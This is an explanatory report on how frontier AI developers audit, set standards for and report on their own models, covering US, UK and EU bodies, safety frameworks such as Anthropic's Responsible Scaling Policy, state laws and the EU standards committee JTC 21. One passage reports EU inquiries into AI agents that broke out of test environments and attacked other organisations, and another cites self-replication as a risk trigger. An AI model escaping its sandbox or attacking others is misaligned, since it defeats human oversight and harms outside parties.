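# Frontier AI Developers as Auditors, Standard-Setters and Sources of Public Information

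## Who is supposed to audit AI, set standards and inform the public

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest current level of capability. Like the makers of medicines or aircraft, they sell a product whose safety most buyers cannot judge. For such products, governments usually rely on organisations other than the seller to perform three functions. Regulators and accredited auditors check whether products and companies meet requirements. Standards organisations write the detailed specifications used in those checks. Statistical and safety agencies, which have no product to sell, collect figures and issue warnings for the public.

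Frontier AI developers now do much of this work themselves. Role expansion occurs when an organisation takes on a function that law or custom assigns to another body. In delegation, a public body formally hands a task to a private one and keeps the power to supervise it or take it back, as when a private laboratory tests lifts under a government licence. A company that becomes the main authority on its own product's dangers simply because no agency has looked into them has expanded its role without any delegation.

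### Three kinds of audit

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering evidence and judging how far it meets the audit criteria. The definition comes from ISO 19011, the international guideline on auditing. The type of audit depends on who conducts it and for whom.

If a factory that makes bicycle brakes has its own staff inspect the production line, that is a first-party audit. It is still a first-party audit if the factory hires a consultant to inspect on its behalf, so using an outsider does not by itself make an audit independent. If the bicycle company that buys the brakes sends inspectors, that is a second-party audit, because the buyer has a stake in the result. If a certification body with no ties to either firm inspects the factory against a published standard, that is a third-party audit. Government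 agencies also count as third parties, according to the common ISO definition reproduced by ERA, the European Union's railway agency. ASQ, the American Society for Quality, adds that a third-party audit can result in a certificate, a licence or a fine.

People in the AI industry use "audit", "evaluation" and "testing" loosely. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) distinguish evaluation, verification and auditing. Evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a model or the company behind it. Verification confirms whether a claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. They reserve "frontier AI audit" for third-party work that checks a developer's safety and security claims, and its practices, against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. They argue that even the best outside assessments of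 AI fall short of what is standard in older industries. They want private firms to do most of the auditing, while governments accredit or supervise auditors, set minimum requirements for their independence and competence, and punish negligent work.

### Standards bodies outside government

A technical standard is a written specification, agreed by a recognised body, that people can use to check a product or process. The two main international bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their members are national standards organisations and committees, and companies employ many of the experts who draft the standards. ISO and IEC jointly publish ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. They have no legal power to impose their standards, so a firm must follow them only where a contract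 or law requires it.

The European bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, have a closer link to the law. They write "harmonised standards" at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference, a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. Companies may prove compliance in another way, but this is usually harder. A private committee's draft can therefore carry great legal weight, even though the committee has no power to give orders. The drafting can also affect when legal rules take effect. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that when the Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the rules for high-risk AI systems in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, it tied the delay partly to whether harmonised standards were ready. Most of those rules now start in December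 2027.

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) attributes governments' reliance on standards bodies to a "technical deficit", meaning that legislators and regulators struggle to turn legal aims into technical requirements quickly. But handing the job to industry creates what the paper calls a "democratic deficit". How much risk to accept in exchange for how much benefit is a question of values, and the people who settle it in a standards committee do not answer to voters. Clark works at Anthropic, so this criticism comes partly from inside a frontier developer.

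### Public information

Statistical offices measure jobs, prices and output, and in many countries they can legally compel firms to answer certain surveys. Safety agencies collect accident reports and publish warnings. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, for instance, alerts hospitals and water companies to flaws in their software. These bodies can be wrong, but they have information on many firms and do not gain when one firm's product looks good.

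AI has a few public sources of this kind. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes a Frontier AI Trends Report on what advanced models can do. In the UK government's announcement, Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, described it as the most robust public evidence yet from a government body on the pace of frontier AI. Leung was assessing the institute's own report and compared it only with evidence from governments.

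### What the public bodies can compel

The main testing body in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute, and the Commerce Department gave it a new name and mandate in 2025. Its official name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). An executive order told federal agencies to refer to AI as "super intelligence", as The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) explains.

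According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the unit's tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and helping industry develop voluntary standards. The document lists no power to demand a model or hold one back. The unit must also, oddly for a neutral tester, guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

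Despite its lack of power, CAISI has had access to frontier models. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 kept the arrangement voluntary. The order directed agencies to draw up a framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and it expressly rules out reading this as mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

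Congress has passed no federal AI law, but California, New York and Illinois have enacted their own rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. The federal government can still stop a model. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. But the country has no standing federal procedure for doing this and no regulator in charge of one.

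UK AISI, which the British government founded in 2023, tests models before and after release, but it too depends on the developers' consent. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, states that "AISI is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models before release nor disclosure of incidents. The report lists ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of any statutory power to obtain models or halt their deployment.

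Testing that depends on a developer's consent can also stop for reasons that have little to do with the developer. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported in October that UK AISI had resumed testing frontier models after the Trump administration had blocked access for testers outside the United States. The plans the UK government announced that month would not change UK AISI's position. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found no new regulatory power in the plans and no obligation on developers.

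The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the exception. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. According to Christoph's article-by-article account, the office can demand documents, evaluate a model using independent experts and access to source code, and require a provider to reduce a risk or, at the extreme, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports the work, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

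So far the office has used only the mildest of these powers, and it is unclear how a developer would respond to a recall order. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical dialogue with providers as the office's "first tool of choice". The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter who said the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, but it had not opened them by 4 December.

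### How far a developer has gone

Giving evidence to a regulator and replacing the regulator are very different acts, yet critics and defenders of the industry tend to discuss both as "influence". A scale of five steps keeps them apart:

1. The developer advises. It offers expertise or a proposal, and a public body decides.
2. The developer supplies data or tools. The public body still does the work, but with materials that the developer controls.
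3. The developer performs the function. It runs the check, drafts the standard or publishes the figures, and others rely on the result.
4. The developer makes decisions that bind others. Competitors, customers or the public have to comply, whether because of a law, a contract or the terms of access to a market.
5. The developer displaces the public body. The agency stops doing the job or never starts, and could not readily take over if the developer quit.

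Anthropic was on the first step in October 2026, when its representatives pitched a draft bill on frontier AI to members of Congress, according to Reuters. The NIST AI Consortium covers the first two steps. Its more than 280 member organisations have included Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, and members contribute expertise, products, data or models, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026). Developers who give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed are on the second step. The government does the testing but could not do it without the developers.

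Role expansion begins at the third step. The fourth is rarer. One candidate is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), the reported working name of a body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. A developer can skip the fourth step and still reach the fifth. For example, nobody has to accept a company's figures on AI and employment, but legislators will quote them if no statistical office collects comparable ones.

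The scale measures distance from the public body, and a high step is not always bad. Hadfield and Clark propose that governments license private regulators, set the outcomes those regulators must achieve, and require AI companies to buy their services. The regulators could legitimately make binding decisions because the government would have delegated that authority to them. They would also have to be independent of the companies they regulate, a requirement that a developer judging itself or its rivals does not meet.

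### When self-testing becomes role expansion

A developer that tests its own model before release is doing what any manufacturer should. ANSI points out that standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 require regular internal audits. In the EU, a toy maker can often go further and assess its own toy, declare that it meets the safety requirements and attach the CE mark. Legislators still write those requirements, and an inspector can take the toy off the shelf, retest it and ban it, so the toy maker does not become a regulator.

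Without legislators' requirements or an inspector, a developer's own test becomes the only check. Self-testing counts as role expansion when outsiders have to accept the developer's result in place of an independent one, most clearly when the developer also chose the pass mark. The role expands further if the developer's judgment determines what other companies may do.

Developers told a House of Commons select committee that they would not release unsafe models. But the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. The committee wants a new regulator, separate from UK AISI, with the power to require independent verification.

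Developers have good reason to test their own models thoroughly, since they know them best and somebody has to test them first. But this doesn't justify anyone else treating the results as final, given that the company is also racing to release the product. Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest and describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early.

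### The commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (ANSI, *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust*, 2023). The eight commitments, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, touched all three functions. The companies promised to test their models with their own staff and outside experts, to create or join a forum for shared safety standards, and to publish reports on the capabilities and limits of each significant new model. Most of these promises applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any other model then on the market. The White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies meant to keep them until regulation covered substantially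 the same issues. More than three years later, Congress has still not passed such regulation. The companies also kept the decision to release a model, and Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* noted at the time that the text did not specify how test results would affect it.

Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the "safe and responsible development" of frontier models. Its founders wanted it to identify best practices and enable independent, standardised evaluations of capabilities and safety. Ee and O'Brien thought the White House's endorsement might ease the worry that antitrust law would hinder such cooperation among competitors. They also noted that Amazon, Meta and Inflection had signed the commitments but were not members of the new body (Amazon and Meta joined in 2024).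 They could not yet tell whether the commitments would become a basis for regulation or an obstacle to it.

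## How developers' own safety policies became legal requirements

In September 2023, two months after the White House announced its voluntary commitments, Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. A safety framework is a public policy in which a developer names dangerous capabilities and the safeguards that each one triggers. Within three years, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had built rules for frontier AI around such frameworks, leaving most of the contents to the companies.

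### From a company policy to a pledge

Anthropic's 2023 policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model gained a certain ability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, Anthropic would add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. It sorted these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It defined ASL-2, for the models of the time, and ASL-3, the next level, but left the higher levels largely undefined. The company also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

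Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes the company's earlier hope for a "race to the top", in which other developers would adopt similar policies that would become industry standards or inform AI laws. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. OpenAI graded models from "low" to "critical" in several categories of risk, and DeepMind defined "critical capability levels", but both kept the if-then structure.

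Governments then turned the format into a pledge. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless the company reduced it. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model that it could not keep below its thresholds. The companies chose the thresholds themselves, and no government could penalise a company for breaking these commitments.

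### What the laws fix and what they leave open

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but it gives little detail on how. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies that detail, and its safety and security chapter begins with a commitment to write a safety framework. A developer may refuse to sign the Code, but it must then find another way to show the AI Office that it complies with the Act.

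American states went further in one respect, by putting the framework into statute. They were already legislating heavily on AI. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 state bills in 2025, almost 150 of which became law, on subjects including deepfakes and biased decision-making. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. The legislature then amended it to follow California's law more closely, and it takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has joined them with SB 315.

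The table compares the two older state laws with the EU Code.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developers covered** | Those training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Largely as in California | Signatories whose models carry systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
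| **Thresholds** | The law defines a catastrophe (over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident); the developer sets the capability thresholds | Largely as in California | The Code names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; harmful manipulation. The developer sets the tiers for each |
| **Tests** | The developer chooses them and publishes a summary of the results | Largely as in California | The Code demands state-of-the-art methods; the developer designs the tests |
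| **Acceptable risk** | The developer decides | The developer decides | The developer writes and justifies its criteria, and may proceed only if the model meets them |
| **Revision** | The developer reviews its framework yearly and publishes material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | Largely as in California | The developer reassesses its framework yearly and sends updates to the AI Office |
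| **Audit** | Not compulsory; the developer describes how it uses third parties | Not compulsory; a new state office oversees developers | Independent evaluators take part in testing, with exceptions |
| **Incident reports** | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This makes a company's promises enforceable, but the company still decides how much to promise. A developer that promises to test every model for ten dangers takes on more legal risk than a rival that promises to test for three. A developer can also weaken its promises later without official approval, as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons.

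The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped the ban. Of the rules in the table, only the EU Code keeps something like the Seoul promise to hold back a model whose risks are too high. Under the Code, too, the developer drafts the test of what is too high, but the AI Office receives the developer's framework and can use its powers under the AI Act if it finds the reasoning poor.

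A company can also put its most ambitious promises in a separate document from the one it writes for regulators. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) calls the policy voluntary, uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning rather than any statutory definition, and leaves the requirements of SB 53 to separate compliance documents, such as the company's Frontier Compliance Framework. A breach of the voluntary policy is therefore not automatically a breach of California law. However, SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could include claims in either document.

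### Drafting the rules with the companies they cover

Developers had a formal role in writing the EU Code. Article 56 of the AI Act lets the AI Office invite all providers of general-purpose models to take part in drawing up codes of practice, while civil society groups, academics and others "may support the process". Independent experts chaired the working groups, and nearly a thousand people and organisations took part, but model providers had dedicated workshops with the chairs. In 2025 two organisations that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, criticised this as privileged access and argued that it had helped weaken the text.

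The companies did not get everything they wanted. Meta refused to sign the Code, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The public could also compare successive drafts, so critics could at least argue about specific passages.

No such record exists for the American review framework that President Trump ordered on 2 June 2026. Mintz's *AI* (2026) identifies the order as Executive Order 14409. According to Mondaq, it followed the arrival of models that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) first reported that the White House met its deadline at the start of August but would not disclose what the framework contained.

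Accounts differ on how much the companies shaped the framework. Data Privacy and Security Insider relays reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director circulated a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that the three jointly submitted edits. The original Axios article mentions only "feedback on a draft". Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* adds that these firms and Meta had not seen the framework's details before officials briefed them on 4 August. These accounts could all be true if the companies commented on an early draft and officials finished the text without them. That would still count as advice on the five-step scale. Without the drafts or the final text, outsiders cannot tell which of the companies' suggestions survived.

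Some of the framework's contents leaked through people briefed on the meetings, whose accounts appear in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed models (those whose developers do not release the underlying files for others to run) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the government must store a model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log their access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their release version. Several parts of the administration will share the reviewing.

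The developers had a fair reason to want such a document. Only weeks after the president had presented testing as voluntary, the Commerce Department banned sharing Anthropic's models with foreign nationals, and Anthropic then suspended them in June. OpenAI and Anthropic complained of inconsistent treatment and hoped the framework would make reviews more predictable, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting*.

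Because the framework is secret, only the firms inside the process get that predictability. The White House planned to share details with participating companies alone, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), leaving other firms, researchers and American allies to guess at them. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported that firms officials had not briefed might decline a review they knew little about. In the same article, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The framework excludes open models, so these developers avoid the review, but they have little say in a policy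 that could later expand to cover them.

National security explains part of the secrecy. The order classifies the tests of a model's hacking ability and the threshold for coverage, and publishing either could help a developer train a model to stay just below that threshold. The order doesn't classify the framework, but a White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The framework remained unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, was among those asking for its release.

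### How Anthropic revised its own policy

The laws let developers revise their frameworks, and Anthropic has the longest public record of doing so. It issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Some changes tightened the policy and others loosened it. Anthropic made several of the loosening changes when an earlier promise had become inconvenient to keep.

Anthropic made the first major revision to its safety policy in October 2024. In its public version history, Anthropic (2026) admits that it completed one round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It extended the interval between tests to six months, saying the shorter one had forced its teams to rush.

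In 2023 Anthropic made a larger promise, to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards, in May 2025 without having kept that promise. It had capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed "warning sign evaluations" it had promised to go with them, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the 2024 revision.

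Days before that release, Anthropic had also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats it covered, where it had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic says in its changelog that the biological danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting round the model's safeguards, and that an employee stealing the model was less likely to cause this. The argument is reasonable, but the company made the decision alone, just before the standard first applied to a product.

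Version 3.0, of February 2026, went much further. The old policy had committed Anthropic to keep the risk from its models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. In the new one, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. It justified this as a collective action problem, because if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace. Some of the higher safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement. For example, the research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

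Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded such promises from any developer were worthless. The person who led the policy's rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work, but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

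In return, the company committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals it calls "nonbinding". Later revisions let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an Anthropic governance body, demand an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. The rewrite made the company's reasoning easier to inspect but removed the promise that had most restricted its behaviour.

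### A threshold that the company judges for itself

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is an example of a developer judging its own position. The threshold addresses the concern that AI systems could speed up AI research until progress outpaces any safeguards.

Under version 3.4, Anthropic meets the threshold in either of two cases. The first is that its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" in progress for reasons that probably involve automated research. This requires the company to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automation explains much of the doubling, so that the trend would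 probably lead to still faster progress.

Doubling the rate here means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and get three times as much out of each unit of it, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years would produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), which a developer moving at double the rate would achieve in one. This is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity, since twice the effort rarely produces twice the progress.

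Anthropic repeatedly rewrote this test as its models approached the threshold. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of the threshold, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. In April the company clarified that it meant double the progress in capabilities rather than double the productivity of researchers. Under the July wording, the threshold is not met if AI tools only offset a slowdown. If progress would have halved without AI but the tools keep the overall pace steady, they have doubled the pace compared with a world without them, yet the threshold remains unmet. Anthropic reasons that a steady pace gives no strong sign of runaway improvement, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

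In its next Risk Report, in August, the company stated that the models did not meet the threshold. It did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research, but it was less confident in this judgement than before, Webull reported. Its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", meaning that models scored too well for the tests to measure further improvement. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the report but had not, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

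Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that on 5 November the outside evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold in its policy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the same day Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on where the company stood against that policy. Five days later, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the progress it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models.

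The policy does not require Anthropic to stop work when it meets the threshold. The company promises to delay development in two situations: if it has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's own are weaker. Anthropic judges whether either situation exists. Otherwise, the main automatic consequence is an outside review of any Risk Report that covers a highly capable model and omits so much that readers cannot assess its conclusions.

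Even this duty depends on interpretation. The policy calls a model highly capable if it crosses the research threshold, but the November declaration was based on the expected pace of progress, not on any current model. The Responsible Scaling Officer, an Anthropic employee, interprets the policy and, with the chief executive, decides whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development should continue. The board and the trust have to approve a Risk Report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

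The declaration is some evidence that a developer won't always judge itself to be below its own threshold. Anthropic announced that it had crossed the threshold while preparing to sell shares, and it did so on the basis of a forecast. But the declaration did the company little harm, so it reveals less about what Anthropic would do if crossing a threshold meant halting a profitable product. The company also has a lot at stake in automated research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi reads the original October filing as making such research the core business plan and warning investors that the company would lose to its rivals without it.

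### Who should be able to move the line

The best argument for flexible frameworks is that the science keeps changing. In 2023 Anthropic treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stricter safeguards. A year later it concluded that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not justify them. Anthropic also says that its models now pass most of the quick tests for biological risk, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. It supported a longer laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models tend to appear before such studies finish. If a legislature had written the 2023 tests into law, companies would have had to keep running poor ones.

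This is a good argument for keeping test methods out of statutes, but a much weaker one for letting the developer decide how much risk the public should bear, or change that decision without anyone else's consent. Legislators can update rules too. SB 53, for instance, sets its coverage threshold at 10²⁶ operations but requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and recommend changes. Legislators must vote on those changes in public, whereas a developer needs only its own board's approval to revise its framework.

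The objection applies even if developers act in good faith. Anthropic published its revisions, usually explained them and sometimes made its policy stricter. But staff who have spent months on a model will find the case for a more lenient reading easier to see than the case against it, and outsiders often lack the data to respond. Publishing every change lets critics see that a standard has changed but doesn't give them the power to reverse it.

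Anthropic's recommendation for the industry goes beyond what any American state in the table requires. Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to determine which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. California's law does not give anyone the job of judging whether the arguments are adequate, though the EU AI Office has the powers to do so.

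## How developers write technical standards

A technical standard can come to bind a whole industry, because customers, insurers and legislators may all require companies to follow it, whereas a safety framework commits only the company that publishes it. Frontier developers have little visible presence on the European committee whose AI standards carry the most legal weight. They are much more active in industry consortia, where a company can publish a specification first and share control of it later.

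### From request to legal presumption

EN 18286, the first standard written for the EU's AI Act, covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for how providers develop, document and maintain high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software.

The standard followed the usual process, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* divides into a request, drafting, a public enquiry, a vote, publication, and citation in the EU's Official Journal. In May 2023, the Commission requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. CEN and CENELEC gave the work to JTC 21, the joint committee on AI they founded in 2021. Experts join it through national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France, and draft the text in working groups.

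The draft of EN 18286 went to public enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that anyone in a member country can comment at that stage, even without belonging to a national standards body. The national bodies then voted, and iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* says the vote closed on 11 June 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, and it took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

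The citation gave providers who follow EN 18286 a presumption of compliance with Article 17 of the AI Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof to an authority that suspects a breach.

The European Commission keeps some control throughout, so the arrangement is delegation rather than role expansion. It described its role in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Seven Commission officials attend JTC 21 as observers, where they advise on the law but do not draft. The Commission can refuse to cite a finished standard, and it can withdraw a citation if a member state or the European Parliament objects, but it cannot rewrite the technical content.

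JTC 21's standards for the EU AI Act cover high-risk systems. General-purpose models, the main product of frontier developers, fall under the Code of Practice instead, and following it creates no presumption of compliance. A frontier developer that doesn't sell high-risk systems therefore has less at stake in JTC 21 than a company that sells hiring or credit-scoring software.

### Who sits on JTC 21

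CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct bars participants from revealing one another's names or employers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) compiled a partial list, mostly from LinkedIn, of 143 people who said they took part or whom others described as taking part. Of these, 54 represented corporations, 24 consultancies, 23 universities and think tanks, and 13 civil society. Corporations and consultancies together made up 55% of the 143.

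Very few of the 54 came from a frontier developer. At least one was a Google employee at the time of the study, and none was identified as working for OpenAI or Anthropic. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four people each, and Amazon had two. Microsoft and Amazon have a stake in frontier models, partly through their investments in OpenAI and Anthropic. But more than half of the corporate representatives came from European firms, in fields such as telecoms and medical devices.

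The count is less certain because the consultants do not have to say who pays them. Some interviewees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large companies hire consultants to speak for them in countries where the companies have no office. A frontier developer could influence standards this way without appearing in the figures, though the study contains no evidence that any does.

Newer figures suggest a larger committee with a different balance. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts JTC 21 at more than 300 experts from over 20 countries, so the LinkedIn search may have missed half of them. The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman cites a questionnaire, launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. This may not contradict the 55%, because the two counts used different methods and categories.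 Some people who call themselves independent may be consultants, for example. The public cannot access the platform that holds the questionnaire's results, and the Commission admits that it has no official statistics.

Headcounts are also a poor measure of who does the work. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. Another expert recalled hearing people from seven countries make very similar points, and then realising that they all had the same line manager. Corporate Europe Observatory, which collected these anonymous accounts, is a critic of the industry. There is also evidence that large companies do not control all of the work, since Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, chairs the working group responsible for risk management and quality management.

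Large technology companies lost the best-documented dispute in the committee. According to an expert interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory, they pushed for JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard for managing AI, as the quality management standard for the AI Act. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also the JTC 21 editor for the same subject. The Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable. Its definition of "risk" is risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act covers risk to people's health, safety and rights. A company using the international definition could have weighed harm to the public against its own profits. JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead, despite the companies' numbers and their influence over the earlier text.

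Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about the committee's secrecy. Her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (25 November 2026), found no maladministration by the Commission but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness. The Commission had resisted applying the rules it uses for its own expert groups, which require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. Those rules would have excluded every company that provides AI systems, along with much of the technical knowledge. That is a good reason to let companies take part, but it does not explain why their names should be kept from the public.

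### How late standards delayed the law

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed the quality management standard by more than a year. The Commission had wanted all the standards in 2025, before the main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. By July 2026, CEN and CENELEC had published only one, EN 18286.

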